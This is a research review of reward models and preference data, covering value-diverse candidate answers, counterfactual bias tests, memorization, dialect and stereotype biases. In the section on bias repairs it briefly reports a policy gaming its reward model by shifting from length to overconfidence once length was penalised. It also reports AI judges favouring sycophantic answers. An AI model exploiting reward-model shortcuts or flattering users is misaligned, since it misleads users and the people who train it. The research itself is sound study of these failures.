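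The GRPO comparison also used unequal KL penalties. Zhang and colleagues raised the penalty when a policy collapsed, for example into answering "no" to almost everything, which happened more often with independently drawn answers. The penalty weight was 0.4 in most runs on independent answers but 0.05 or 0.1 in most runs on varied answers, so optimization was often weaker with independent answers. Varied answers still did better where the weights were equal. With a weight of 0.1, the smaller model reached 82.7% for traditional values after training on varied answers and 51.2% after training on independent draws from one model.

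Using the same judge to label and evaluate the answers is reasonable for testing whether a preference can be learned, because a model could learn even a flawed judge's preferences. The failure with ordinary candidates is therefore convincing. The success with varied candidates is harder to interpret. The judge's labels matched hand labels on 85.8% of comparisons for the traditional dimension and 78.3% for the survival dimension, so the model could have learned the judge's mistakes along with the intended value.

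Some of the adapted models' answers suggest this happened. When asked how to make a sustainable small garden, a model tuned toward traditional values began with "For the Traditionalist" and then gave ordinary advice about drip irrigation and mulch. The training answers probably contained such labels because the model had written them as contrasting viewpoints. A judge looking for traditional values might reward the label even when the advice is much the same as in the other answers.

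The win rates also don't measure whether the answers were good. Asking one model for different answers lowered chat quality in Li and Khashabi's experiments, so getting answers with more varied values may also lower their quality.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the same sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the five survey countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the candidate answers. In the first turn of a conversation, raters saw three answers written together and one default answer, and in later turns they saw four written together. Zhang and colleagues instructed the model not to open with phrases that announce a perspective, which should prevent labels like the one in the gardening answer.

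At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on the same answers instead of inferring it from different people's choices on different prompts. The median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which gives personalization methods more data on each person. Raters also wrote a reason for 44% of their choices, and these reasons could show, for example, whether someone picked a religious reply because it was religious or because it was short.

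Llama-3.3-70B generated the shared prompts under instructions to avoid politics, human rights, health and several other sensitive subjects. The part of the dataset best suited to measuring disagreement therefore leaves out some of the subjects people disagree about most. Raters wrote the remaining prompts themselves and were encouraged to discuss something important to them, but far fewer people judged each of those prompts.

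A data-labeling company recruited the raters and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Raters had to pass a training stage with attention checks, and the researchers removed more than 350 people for repeated poor work. Everyone needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the auditors wanted reasons written in English.

Zhang and colleagues had hoped to recruit raters who matched each country's users of generative AI on age, gender, ethnicity and education, but found this difficult. Men made up 69% of the Indian raters. People over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. Only 8% of the American raters and 7% of the French ones had no education beyond secondary school. A second round of recruitment brought in more people from underrepresented groups, and the researchers also selected a subset of 2,215 people who roughly match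 their countries on age, gender and ethnicity. They could not balance it on education and warn against treating it as fully representative. The training data came from a different and narrower group of people than the YouGov survey, which had representative samples.

This shortage of less educated raters seems to affect reward models trained on the data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small reward model 25 times on different subsets of the English comparisons from the balanced raters. Each rater's choices were included in 20 runs and left out of the other five. The models did noticeably worse on left-out raters who had at most finished secondary school. These raters did not differ from the others in their English or the topics they discussed.

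Nearly all the less educated participants came from the second round of recruitment, so Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorized a trace of how the dataset was assembled. A simpler possibility is that less educated people prefer somewhat different answers, so a model trained mostly on graduates predicts their choices poorly. The two explanations are hard to separate because education and recruitment round overlap almost completely. Under either explanation, adding a modest number of late recruits did not make the reward model equally accurate for everyone.

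On PRISM, the reward models relied heavily on recognizing which of the 21 models had written an answer. Community Alignment removes that shortcut by using one model for all the candidates. But Verhoeven and colleagues found the differences between its candidates subtler and harder to characterize. Instructing a model to represent diverse values may therefore produce less contrast than the coverage figures suggest.

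### Whether prompted variety is what people want

When a developer asks a language model for answers that reflect diverse values, raters see only the range of values the model produces. For the user who was procrastinating, Llama-3.3-70B offered distraction, productivity, self-care and living in the moment. These attitudes differ, but nobody checked whether they match those of people with different values. The model may also write a caricature. A religious person might reject the answer about obeying one's mother because it sounds like an outsider's idea of tradition, and the dataset would then record a vote against traditional values.

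Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their positive result covers only two value dimensions. They point to varied sets of answers that go beyond those dimensions, but the sets show only that the answers differ from one another. A stronger test would check whether the prompted answers cover the answers that people write themselves. The researchers collected some of these in the exploratory study, but they used them to choose the dimensions and did not run this check.

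*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) breaks people's free-form answers to a question into separate claims and measures how many of them a model's answer covers. Applied to sets of candidate answers, this method could show whether asking for diverse values brings in views that people actually express or only adds variety that doesn't reflect those views.

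The same work found that models cover fewer viewpoints once a user reveals a belief. That could affect Community Alignment, where raters wrote every prompt after the first turn and many discussed their own values. If the instruction to vary the answers does not fully offset this, the candidate answers in those conversations will lean toward what the rater has said, leaving fewer chances to learn which other answers that person might have preferred.

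## Tests of reward models for length, format and other surface features

Candidate answers that differ in outlook usually differ in other ways too. A religious reply to a grieving person may also be longer, warmer or more neatly formatted than a secular one, and the rater's choice does not show which difference mattered. A reward model trained on such choices may have learned to score the formatting.

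In a counterfactual test, researchers change a single feature of an answer and score both versions with the reward model. If the scores differ, the reward model responds to that feature. Researchers can then show both versions to people to see whether they respond to the feature in the same way. This test is more informative than checking whether long answers get high scores, because long answers often contain more information.

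### Changing one feature at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran this test on five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For example, when the question is about the benefits of exercise, a plain answer mentions healthy blood pressure, while the jargon version uses the phrase "hemodynamic homeostasis". A vague answer mentions many benefits without explaining any of them.

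A language model that adds jargon to an answer may also tidy its grammar, which could also change the score. To limit this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it, and compared the two rewrites. Removing a feature is probably less reliable than adding one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), an AI judge rated direct rewrites 9.4 out of 10 on average when they added something to an answer, but 8.0 when they removed something.

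The study used 100 queries for each feature. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, and each sycophancy query expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy. Three people judged each pair of responses, and the majority's choice was final. Most of the judges were paid participants in the US and UK, but three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because those queries were about language-processing research.

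The four reward models had between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same version of the Skywork preference collection. Bharadwaj and colleagues calculated skew and miscalibration for each feature. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority pick different versions.

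Averaged over the five features, miscalibration was 39.4%. It was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, 40.6% for sycophancy and only 12.6% for structure.

The 39.4% disagreement rate overstates the bias, because two judges can disagree without either of them leaning toward a feature. On length, the reward models picked the padded version in 60.1% of pairs and the human majority picked it in 33.7%, so they must have disagreed on at least 26% of pairs. Across the five features, the models' rate and the human rate differed by 20.5 points on average, so only about half of the 39.4% has to come from a lean toward or away from a feature. The other disagreements went in both directions and roughly canceled out.

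Some of those are probably noise in the human verdicts. Agreement among the raters on length was 71.9%, counting a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two-thirds, so they were unanimous on only about 16% of pairs. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous 25% of the time, although these raters could also answer "tie", which makes unanimity rarer. The verdict on any single padded answer therefore means little, but the overall rate of 33.7%, from about 90 usable pairs, is well below half.

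Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three commercial language models as judges. These models picked the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time. People picked it about half the time, and the reward models picked it slightly less often than people did. Developers who replace human raters with AI ones may therefore add a bias that these reward models did not have.

### Whether people really want length and lists

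People may like long answers and lists, in which case a reward model that favors them is accurate. This is true of lists, where the human majority and the reward models each picked the structured version 89.5% of the time.

It is less successful for length, where people tended to prefer shorter answers and reward models longer ones. But GPT-4o was instructed to make the answer longer and change nothing else, so people were rejecting padding. The result does not show that people dislike longer answers that contain more information. The participants also had to justify each choice in writing, and someone who is skimming might choose differently.

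Tests that use math problems depend less on taste, because an answer is right or wrong regardless of what people prefer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, collected three answers to each problem in a grade-school set: a wrong one, a correct one of about the same length (around 170 words), and a correct one padded to nearly 480 words. Padding should not change how often a reward model scores the correct answer above the wrong one.

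Answer length affected all five reward models tested. An older model built from DeBERTa did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models picked the correct answer less often once it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected, leaving the models biased against them.

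Fein and colleagues also added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. When the correct answer included this hedge, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models usually scored the confident one higher, although a well-informed user would prefer the hedged one because it was less misleading.

### Tracing the biases to the training data

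To look for the source of these biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data that all four reward models had trained on. Structured answers beat unstructured ones 65.5% of the time, and answers with jargon beat those without it 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the correlation between each feature and the choices averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

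This is consistent with reward models picking up small imbalances in the data and exaggerating them, but it is only suggestive. In the training pairs, the structured answer may have won because it was also more complete. The two correlations come from the rewritten pairs, so neither measures an imbalance in the training data. The explanation also fits the individual features poorly. Structure had the larger of the two imbalances, yet reward models and people agreed most on it. Length had about the same relationship to the choices in the training sample as in the survey, where people mostly rejected padding, so the labels in that sample do not obviously explain why the models favored it. A reward model can also inherit preferences from the language model it starts from, as the experiments on "freedom" and "love" showed.

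A stronger test is to change the training data and retrain the reward model. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) did this with the same Skywork collection and measured the bias with RM-Bench, which has each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. The better answer has the richer style in Easy pairs, the same style in Normal pairs, and the plainer style in Hard pairs. A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three.

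Wang and colleagues first trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters in the ordinary way. It scored 87.6% on Easy pairs but only 42.4% on Hard ones, which is worse than chance on pairs where style favored the worse response. They then sampled many slightly altered copies of this model. If the copies that fit a training pair well also tended to do well on Hard pairs, giving that pair more weight should raise Hard accuracy. They calculated a weight for each of about 74,500 pairs, aiming to make the model worse on Easy pairs and better on Hard ones. About 5% of the weights were negative, so they reversed the labels of those pairs, then retrained the model from the start using the weights.

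Averaged over five runs, Hard accuracy rose to 56.6% and Easy accuracy fell to 73.6%. The gap between them shrank from 45 points to 17, although the prompts and answers were the same. This is the best evidence that the content of a preference dataset controls much of a reward model's style bias. The same weights also worked for Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly for a Llama model, which suggests that they reflect something about the data and not just one network.

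The retrained model was no better at judging content: its accuracy on Normal pairs went from 70.6% to 69.1%, and its overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy on Hard pairs rose by 36 points on chat prompts but by only 0.3 points on code. The gain is probably overstated, because RM-Bench was used both to set the weights and to measure the result.

One side effect suggests that length is sometimes a valid cue. On sensitive-sounding prompts that a model should answer, Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. The longer answer was rightly preferred in those pairs, so a reward model trained to discount length learned less from them. A version with separate targets for each subject avoided some of the drop. It raised Hard accuracy by 10.2 points and overall accuracy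 by 1.7, but lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 1.4 for the simpler version.

### Adding counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by adding training data, using counterfactual data augmentation. They looked for training pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, and kept the other answer labeled as the winner. They made 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature and fine-tuned the four reward models on them. For structure and jargon, they also included some Chatbot Arena comparisons.

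Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap in skew between models and people fell from 20.5 points to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench barely changed. Results differed greatly between features, as shown here in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
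| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Judged by agreement with people, the repair clearly improved the reward models only on vagueness and jargon. It may have made them worse on structure and sycophancy, because they had favored these features no more than people did, and the repair pushed their preference for both below the human rate.

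The added pairs would tend to cause this. The feature always appears in the losing answer, so the pairs train the reward model to treat lists as bad, when it should learn only that a list does not improve a poor answer. To learn that a feature is irrelevant, the model would need pairs in which the feature appears in the better answer as often as in the worse one. The test was also easy for this method, because GPT-4o made both the training and test edits from the same kind of instructions. Some of the improvement may not carry over to padding or jargon that a fine-tuned policy writes in its own way.

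When Bharadwaj and colleagues combined the pairs for length, jargon and vagueness, results improved on all three, but the RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%. The skew for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the human rate of 33.7%. The skew for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%.

They did not fine-tune a policy with the repaired reward models, so they did not show how the repairs affect a trained policy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that correcting one bias can cause other problems in the policy. They trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning with a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter as intended, but they also became overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions dropped. Confidence and accuracy did not change when the model was trained without the penalty, so the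 penalty caused the change. Once length no longer raised the reward, the policy apparently found another feature that the reward model scored highly.

That penalty acted on the score, not the data, but any repair that targets one feature carries a similar risk. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful repair from one that has moved the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. Telling them apart requires measuring several features at once in answers from a policy optimized against the repaired reward model. They surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported evidence to establish success.

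### Giving less weight to fragile pairs

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactual answers during training, though not as training examples, to find pairs that the reward model is getting right for superficial reasons. Before training, simple rules produce altered versions of each winning answer, for example by removing Markdown, cutting repetition or toning down confident phrases. For math and code, the rules leave every number unchanged.

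During training, the current reward model scores the original and altered versions against the same losing answer. A pair's sensitivity, s, is the average change in the score gap, plus a penalty if the alteration makes the losing answer come out ahead. The pair then gets the weight

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

If the winner leads by 2.0 points before its formatting is removed and by 1.6 points afterward, the drop, s, is 0.4 and the pair counts for 60% of its normal weight. If removing the formatting eliminates the whole lead, the pair keeps only the minimum weight of 10%. No pair is dropped, because some pairs whose lead depends on formatting still contain useful information.

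Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen3-based reward models on HelpSteer3. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs rose from 41.3% with ordinary training to 50.0%, and the 8-billion-parameter model's rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Accuracy on Easy pairs barely fell, unlike with the reweighting of the Skywork data, and accuracy on Normal pairs improved. The extra scoring increased the resources needed for training by about 12%.

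When the researchers measured sensitivity only once, before training, Hard accuracy fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. A model that has not yet learned any preferences has no shortcuts to detect, so the early measurements mark the wrong pairs. Adding the altered answers as extra training pairs did slightly worse than using them only to set the weights. This result is not direct evidence against the method of Bharadwaj and colleagues, because they altered the losing answers instead of the winning ones.

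These are useful gains from a method that needs few resources, but the smaller model's 50.0% on Hard pairs, where style favors the worse answer, is still no better than guessing. The method also checks only the features its rules can change, so it could not detect a dependence on, say, which language model wrote the answer.

### What reward models memorize

Verhoeven and colleagues looked for shortcuts of that less visible kind by measuring counterfactual memorization. For each comparison in a dataset, they asked how much better a reward model predicts the rater's choice when it has trained on that comparison:

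memorization = average P(chosen answer wins), comparison in the training data − average P(chosen answer wins), comparison left out

If reward models give the chosen answer in a comparison a 90% chance when trained on that comparison and a 55% chance when trained without it, the comparison's memorization value is 0.35. A comparison that follows the same pattern as many others will have a value near zero, because the model can learn the pattern from the others.

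To estimate both averages, Verhoeven and colleagues used their 25 reward models trained on subsets of Community Alignment's English comparisons (about 137,000 pairs) and trained 25 more on subsets of PRISM (about 58,000 pairs). When they left out one of a person's choices, they left out all of them, so that a model could not learn that person's tastes from their other ratings. They then described the answers with 84 features, including length, emotion and politeness, and added what the datasets recorded about raters and conversations. Finally, they looked for the features that best predicted memorization.

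In PRISM, the best predictor of a rater's preference was which language model had written each answer. The reward models were not given the language models' names, but they learned from the writing style which ones people tended to like and scored new answers accordingly. When a rater preferred an answer from an unpopular model, the reward models predicted this correctly only by memorizing it. This shortcut works quite well within PRISM, where the popular models probably did write better answers on average, but it would give too high a score to a policy that copied a popular model's style without its substance.

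Memorization also improved the reward model's predictions most on comparisons where people had a strong preference. Ideally, the model would handle these obvious cases with general rules and memorize only the exceptions. In PRISM, the training loss partly explains the result, because it included the size of the gap between the rater's scores. Community Alignment showed the same pattern, and its evidence is more convincing because its training loss contained no such information. The researchers estimated the strength of preference separately, from prompts that several people had judged.

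This is likely because the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as a score gap widens, so training can continue reducing the loss on easy pairs after the model has stopped learning anything useful from them.

Length showed the opposite pattern. The reward models usually predicted wins for longer or more complex answers without training on those comparisons, but they often had to memorize the cases where the shorter answer had won. The most heavily memorized PRISM pairs included some with one-word winning answers. Similarly, the models readily predicted wins for answers that complied with a request, but had to memorize the cases where people preferred a refusal. On unfamiliar prompts, they would default to favoring long, compliant answers.

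In Community Alignment, information about the raters mattered more. The main effect was that predictions were weaker for unseen raters with less education. These raters made up about 14% of the raters in this part of the dataset, and nearly all of them were recruited late.

These findings are all associations, because Verhoeven and colleagues did not remove a feature from the data and retrain the reward models. They also deliberately trained for three passes over the data, although accuracy on unseen comparisons was best after one. The extra passes probably exaggerate how much an ordinary reward model memorizes. The reward models had only 1 billion parameters, but a smaller set of runs with 3 billion gave very similar results.

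### Following a stated preference

How long, formal or technical an answer should be often depends on the user, so a reward model that always prefers one style will be wrong for some users, even if it suits most. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adjust when the prompt makes the user's preference clear.

For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another language model then compared the four and wrote a prompt for each, intended to fit only that answer. In one task about the meaning of "armed robbery", a request for a precise legal definition is paired with a terse, formal answer, and a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop is paired with a chatty one. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, to check whether small changes in wording alter the ranking.

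This design reverses the usual counterfactual test by keeping the answers the same and changing the prompt. It also removes any advantage from consistently favoring one style. A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four answers identically every time, so it would get exactly 50% of the pairwise comparisons right and pick the right answer out of four 25% of the time.

Of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested, the best got 69.97% of pairs right, about what a model would score if it followed the stated preference on 40% of pairs and a fixed bias on the rest. When the task was to pick one answer out of four, a large language model that ranked all four at once did best, with 49.27% right. But it gave the same ranking for all three wordings of a request only 16% of the time. The best conventional reward model did so 58% of the time and picked the right answer almost as often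 as the language model.

More and better-curated data seem to have helped only a little. Two of the conventional reward models were built from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The one trained on the original Skywork data got 64.7% of pairs right, and the one trained on its far larger successor got 68.0%. Most ordinary preference datasets contain few sets of comparisons in which the same answer wins for one user and loses for another, so training on even a very large one may do little to make a reward model's scores depend on the style the prompt calls for.

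RMGAP may make reward models look worse than they are. Language models wrote all the prompts and answers, and AI reviewers did most of the checking, although people inspected a random 20% of the tasks. Some prompts may suit the other answers better than the scoring assumes. Zhou and Li did not give people the same test. They also didn't fine-tune any policies, so it is unknown whether a reward model that scores higher on RMGAP would produce a chatbot that adapts better to its users.

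## Tests of reward models for dialect, social group and values

People can write the same answer in more than one dialect, so dialect is a surface feature like length or formatting. Unlike those features, it can also indicate who is writing. A reward model that gives low scores to answers in a dialect, or judges them inaccurately, may therefore serve some groups of users worse than others.

Researchers have looked for this and for related problems, such as scores that match some groups' opinions better than others' or that favor stereotypes. A difference in scores may come from the preference data, the language model that the reward model started from, or the design of the test.

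### Accuracy on African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by Black people in the US and Canada. They compared it with White Mainstream English, their term for what is more often called standard American English. They took 1,843 RewardBench items that contained no code and translated the prompts and both answers into AAL, using 20 grammar and spelling rules that AAL speakers had checked in earlier work.

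All 17 reward models were less accurate after the translation, by 1 to 7 percentage points. Average accuracy fell from about 78% to 74%, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. If the translation preserves meaning, the better answer stays the same, so accuracy should not have changed.

The drop is hard to interpret because the reward models may have scored the content wrongly, or they may have given a lower score to whichever answer had more unusual grammar and spelling. In one example, a user asks for their partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a polite refusal above the answer "1234" in mainstream English, but below it after translation. The translation rules had dropped several words and endings from the refusal and changed "the device" to "deh device", but they left the number unchanged. In four of the eight reversals that Mire and colleagues print, the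 worse answer was a number or a one-line refusal that the rules barely changed.

A second test measured the dialect penalty directly by comparing scores for AAL and mainstream versions of the same texts. All 17 models scored the mainstream version of the RewardBench texts higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. On 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets and their mainstream equivalents, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the AAL version higher, and two showed no significant difference. The two results are not directly comparable because tweets without a prompt are unlike chatbot answers, but some of the large penalty on the RewardBench texts may come from the machine translation rather than the dialect.

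When the prompt was in AAL, all 17 models still scored a mainstream reply above an AAL one. Some users may prefer mainstream replies, though that would not justify the models' lower accuracy on AAL text. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

### Whether the training data lack dialect

To find out how much AAL the reward models had trained on, Mire and colleagues used a classifier that scores how closely a text resembles the language of AAL speakers. For the 13 models with public training data, the average score was between 0.05 and 0.08.

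The same classifier scored human-written AAL texts at 0.39 and RewardBench's mainstream answers at 0.06, so a score is not the share of AAL in a dataset, and a dataset with no AAL would probably score about 0.06. The training sets therefore seem to contain very little AAL, which Mire and colleagues consider a plausible partial explanation for the drop in accuracy.

If this were the main explanation, models whose training data scored higher should have lost less accuracy. The published figures give a correlation of about −0.3 between the score and the size of the drop. With only 13 models and scores that hardly vary, this correlation could easily be due to chance.

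Two of the models allow a more controlled comparison. Both started from Llama 3 8B and trained on the same ten public datasets, but one also trained on OffsetBias, a dataset designed to reduce other biases in AI evaluators. Translation into AAL lowered that model's accuracy by 5 points and the other's by 2. The model with the extra data was still more accurate on AAL, at 83% compared with 81%, because it had been more accurate before translation. General improvements can apparently raise accuracy for both dialects while widening the gap between them.

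### A less regular pattern

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) found no consistent penalty in ten other reward models. Its main test used 1,200 reasoning problems, each written in both dialects and paired with the same correct answer, so only the question varied.

On average, the reward models scored the mainstream version 0.43 higher on algorithm problems, but scored the AAL version 0.08 higher on logic and 0.14 higher on planning. There was no significant difference on math. Five models favored mainstream questions overall, three favored AAL questions, and two favored neither. The starting model's stage of training also seemed to matter. Of two reward models that the research institute Ai2 built from Llama 3.1 8B, the one built from the base version favored mainstream questions, and the one built from the instruction-tuned version favored AAL questions.

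These differences probably matter little for fine-tuning. The test compares scores across two prompts, but fine-tuning depends only on score gaps between answers to the same prompt. If a reward model lowers the score of every answer to a question in AAL by 0.4, the ranking of those answers stays the same, and so does the policy that the exact solution produces.

A second test avoids this problem. Elle used Christian and colleagues' exhaustive token search with a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word or part of a word. Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "lil" and "wanna", scored on average about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than tokens found only in the mainstream texts. But the mainstream tokens included "Calculate" and "regardless", which are poor answers in any dialect, so the test doesn't separate the effect of dialect from those of meaning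 and formality.

The two studies are compatible. Mire and colleagues found that reward models scored answers in AAL lower, while Elle's main test changed only the question. A reward model could score AAL answers low without reacting consistently to AAL questions. Context may explain the single-token result, since "lil" suits a playful one-word reply better than a medical explanation. A reward model may also learn from ordinary preference data that misspelled answers tend to be rejected, and could then treat "deh device" as a typing error.

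If the comparisons never vary dialect, the reward model could give it a weight of either sign, as with brevity in the two-feature example. A shortage of AAL should therefore lower accuracy and make preferences erratic, which is roughly what the two studies found. A consistent penalty on answers in AAL would need some further cause, such as a general lesson the model learned about spelling, or raters who look down on the dialect.

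The starting model is another possible cause. Elle measured how well nine base models, before any preference training, predicted the same problems in each dialect. All nine did worse on AAL. The average gap was 0.56 nats, so a typical token was about 1.75 times less probable in AAL. In a separate test of instruction-tuned language models, AAL questions reduced accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with at most 1.2 points for questions with random character errors or in other languages. Nobody ran the same comparison on the reward models.

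Mire and colleagues show that reward models are less accurate on text translated into African American Language, but neither their study nor Elle's shows that preference data caused this. Elle trained no models and says the experiments cannot identify the cause.

A training experiment could test whether reward models are less accurate on African American Language (AAL) because their training data lacks it. Researchers would start from one language model and train reward models on three versions of a dataset: the original, one in which AAL speakers had rewritten both answers in a tenth of the pairs, and one with random misspellings in those same pairs. If only the AAL version closed the accuracy gap, missing dialect would be the likely cause. Researchers could then ask AAL speakers and other people to label the same rewritten pairs to see whether raters' attitudes add a penalty.

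### Whose opinions the scores match

In an earlier study, Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared reward scores with public opinion. The main source was OpinionQA, a collection of 493 questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans, with responses from 60 groups defined by traits such as age, income and religion. Seven open reward models scored every possible answer to each question. Elle converted the scores into probabilities:

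P(answer) = exp(score of answer) / sum of exp(score) over all answers to the question

The next step was to measure the distance between these probabilities and the share of each group that had chosen each answer. When the answers have an order, such as "very good" to "very bad", the distance counts how much probability would have to move and how many steps it would have to go. For a question with n answers,

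alignment = 1 − distance / (n − 1)

and a group's alignment with a reward model is the average over all the questions. A value of 1 is a perfect match.

Absolute alignment depended mostly on the reward model, but the ordering of the groups was more consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was high for income groups (0.91), political parties (0.83) and age groups (0.80), but much lower for ethnic groups (0.30) and close to zero for citizens and noncitizens (0.05).

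The groups that ranked high included people with family incomes below $30,000, people who chose "Other" as their political party, Southerners, and people with less formal education. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. One would not expect this ranking if raters simply passed on their own opinions, because most raters for the best-documented early datasets had degrees.

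A group's position may also depend on how divided its members are. Suppose a question has three ordered answers and a group splits 50–30–20 between them. The table shows how closely three imaginary reward models align with this group.

| Scores for the three answers | Probabilities | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.85 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 58%, 21%, 21% | 0.96 |
| 5, 0, 0 | 99%, 1%, 1% | 0.66 |

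The third model gives its highest score to the answer the group most prefers, yet it does worse than the first, which scores all answers equally. The result depends heavily on the scale of the scores, which varies widely between reward models and could explain much of the difference in absolute alignment.

Nearly flat scores could also produce a consistent ordering of groups, because a reward model with such scores would align better with divided groups than with united ones, whatever they believed. The model with equal scores has an alignment of 0.85 with the first group but 0.63 with a second group that splits 80–15–5. People with strong ideologies probably agree with one another more than most groups do, so they would rank low. Testing a model that scores every answer equally alongside the others would show how much of the ordering this effect explains.

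Three of the seven reward models came from the same project, OpenAssistant, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence. All seven date from 2024 or earlier. The ordering was less consistent on PRISM, where the rank correlations for different traits ranged from 0.08 to 0.66.

Elle then tried to steer the reward models by adding a description of a person, such as their age or religion, to the prompt. This rarely brought the scores closer to the opinions of the group described, and most models matched the group better without the description. Like the results on style from Zhou and Li, this suggests that reward models make little use of information about the user in the prompt.

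The study shows that the scores fit some groups' survey answers better than others'. To tell whether this is a bias toward those groups' opinions, someone would need to check the effect of flat scores. The study also does not test whether preference data cause the difference. A direct test would have different groups rate the same answers to questions on politics and religion, then train a separate copy of the same starting model on each group's choices. If the data determine whose opinions a reward model matches, each model should move toward the opinions of the group whose choices it was trained on. The shared prompts in Community Alignment avoid politics, so this test would need new comparisons.

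### Stereotypes that cancel in an average

Tests for stereotypes define which answer to avoid, whereas opinion surveys have no correct answers. StereoSet gives a context, such as a sentence about a Hispanic professor, and three possible next sentences. One expresses a stereotype, one contradicts it, and one is unrelated to the context. Elle's seven older models showed no common pattern on this test, and several picked the unrelated sentence about as often as the others. Those models may have been too weak for their choices to reveal much about stereotypes.

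Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, ran StereoSet and four other tests on 27 models and studied five strong ones in detail, including Skywork-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model built from Llama 3.1. Across StereoSet, Skywork-8B looked almost perfectly neutral, choosing the sentence that contradicts the stereotype 49% of the time. Their results for each type of stereotype imply the following counts.

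| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Chose the sentence against the stereotype | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 88 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 349 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 558 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 47 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 1,042 | 49% |

The preference for stereotypes about gender and profession almost exactly cancels the preference against those about race and religion. The overall share also depends on the mix of questions. It would still be 49% if all four types had the same number of pairs, but a test with only gender and race questions, in equal numbers, would give 47%, and one with only race and religion questions would give 59%.

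Other reward models gave the same gender result as Skywork-8B. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favored stereotypes about gender and 12 did so for professions, and none significantly favored the opposite in either category. On race, seven favored the stereotype and seven favored the sentence against it.

### Whether better reward models are less biased

Ghazaryan and Dönmez also checked whether a high RewardBench score goes with avoiding stereotypes. They had scores for 24 models. Thirteen were dedicated reward models, and the other 11 were policies tuned with DPO or similar methods, scored by how much that tuning had raised the probability of each answer.

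| Type of stereotype | Correlation with RewardBench, all 24 models | Dedicated reward models only |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Religion | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Gender | −0.37 | 0.18 |

The negative figure for gender falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07) and reflects the mix of models, so it does not show that better reward models are more sexist. The tuned policies had lower benchmark scores and were close to neutral on gender, while dedicated reward models favored gender stereotypes whether they ranked high or low.

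The correlations for race and religion are stronger, but they disappear when models are compared only with others from the same base-model family. Choosing a higher-scoring reward model within a family would therefore probably not reduce these stereotypes. The base model may matter more than the benchmark score, as it did for the values that Christian and colleagues studied. Models in a family can also share training data and methods, so this pattern does not rule out the preference data as a cause.

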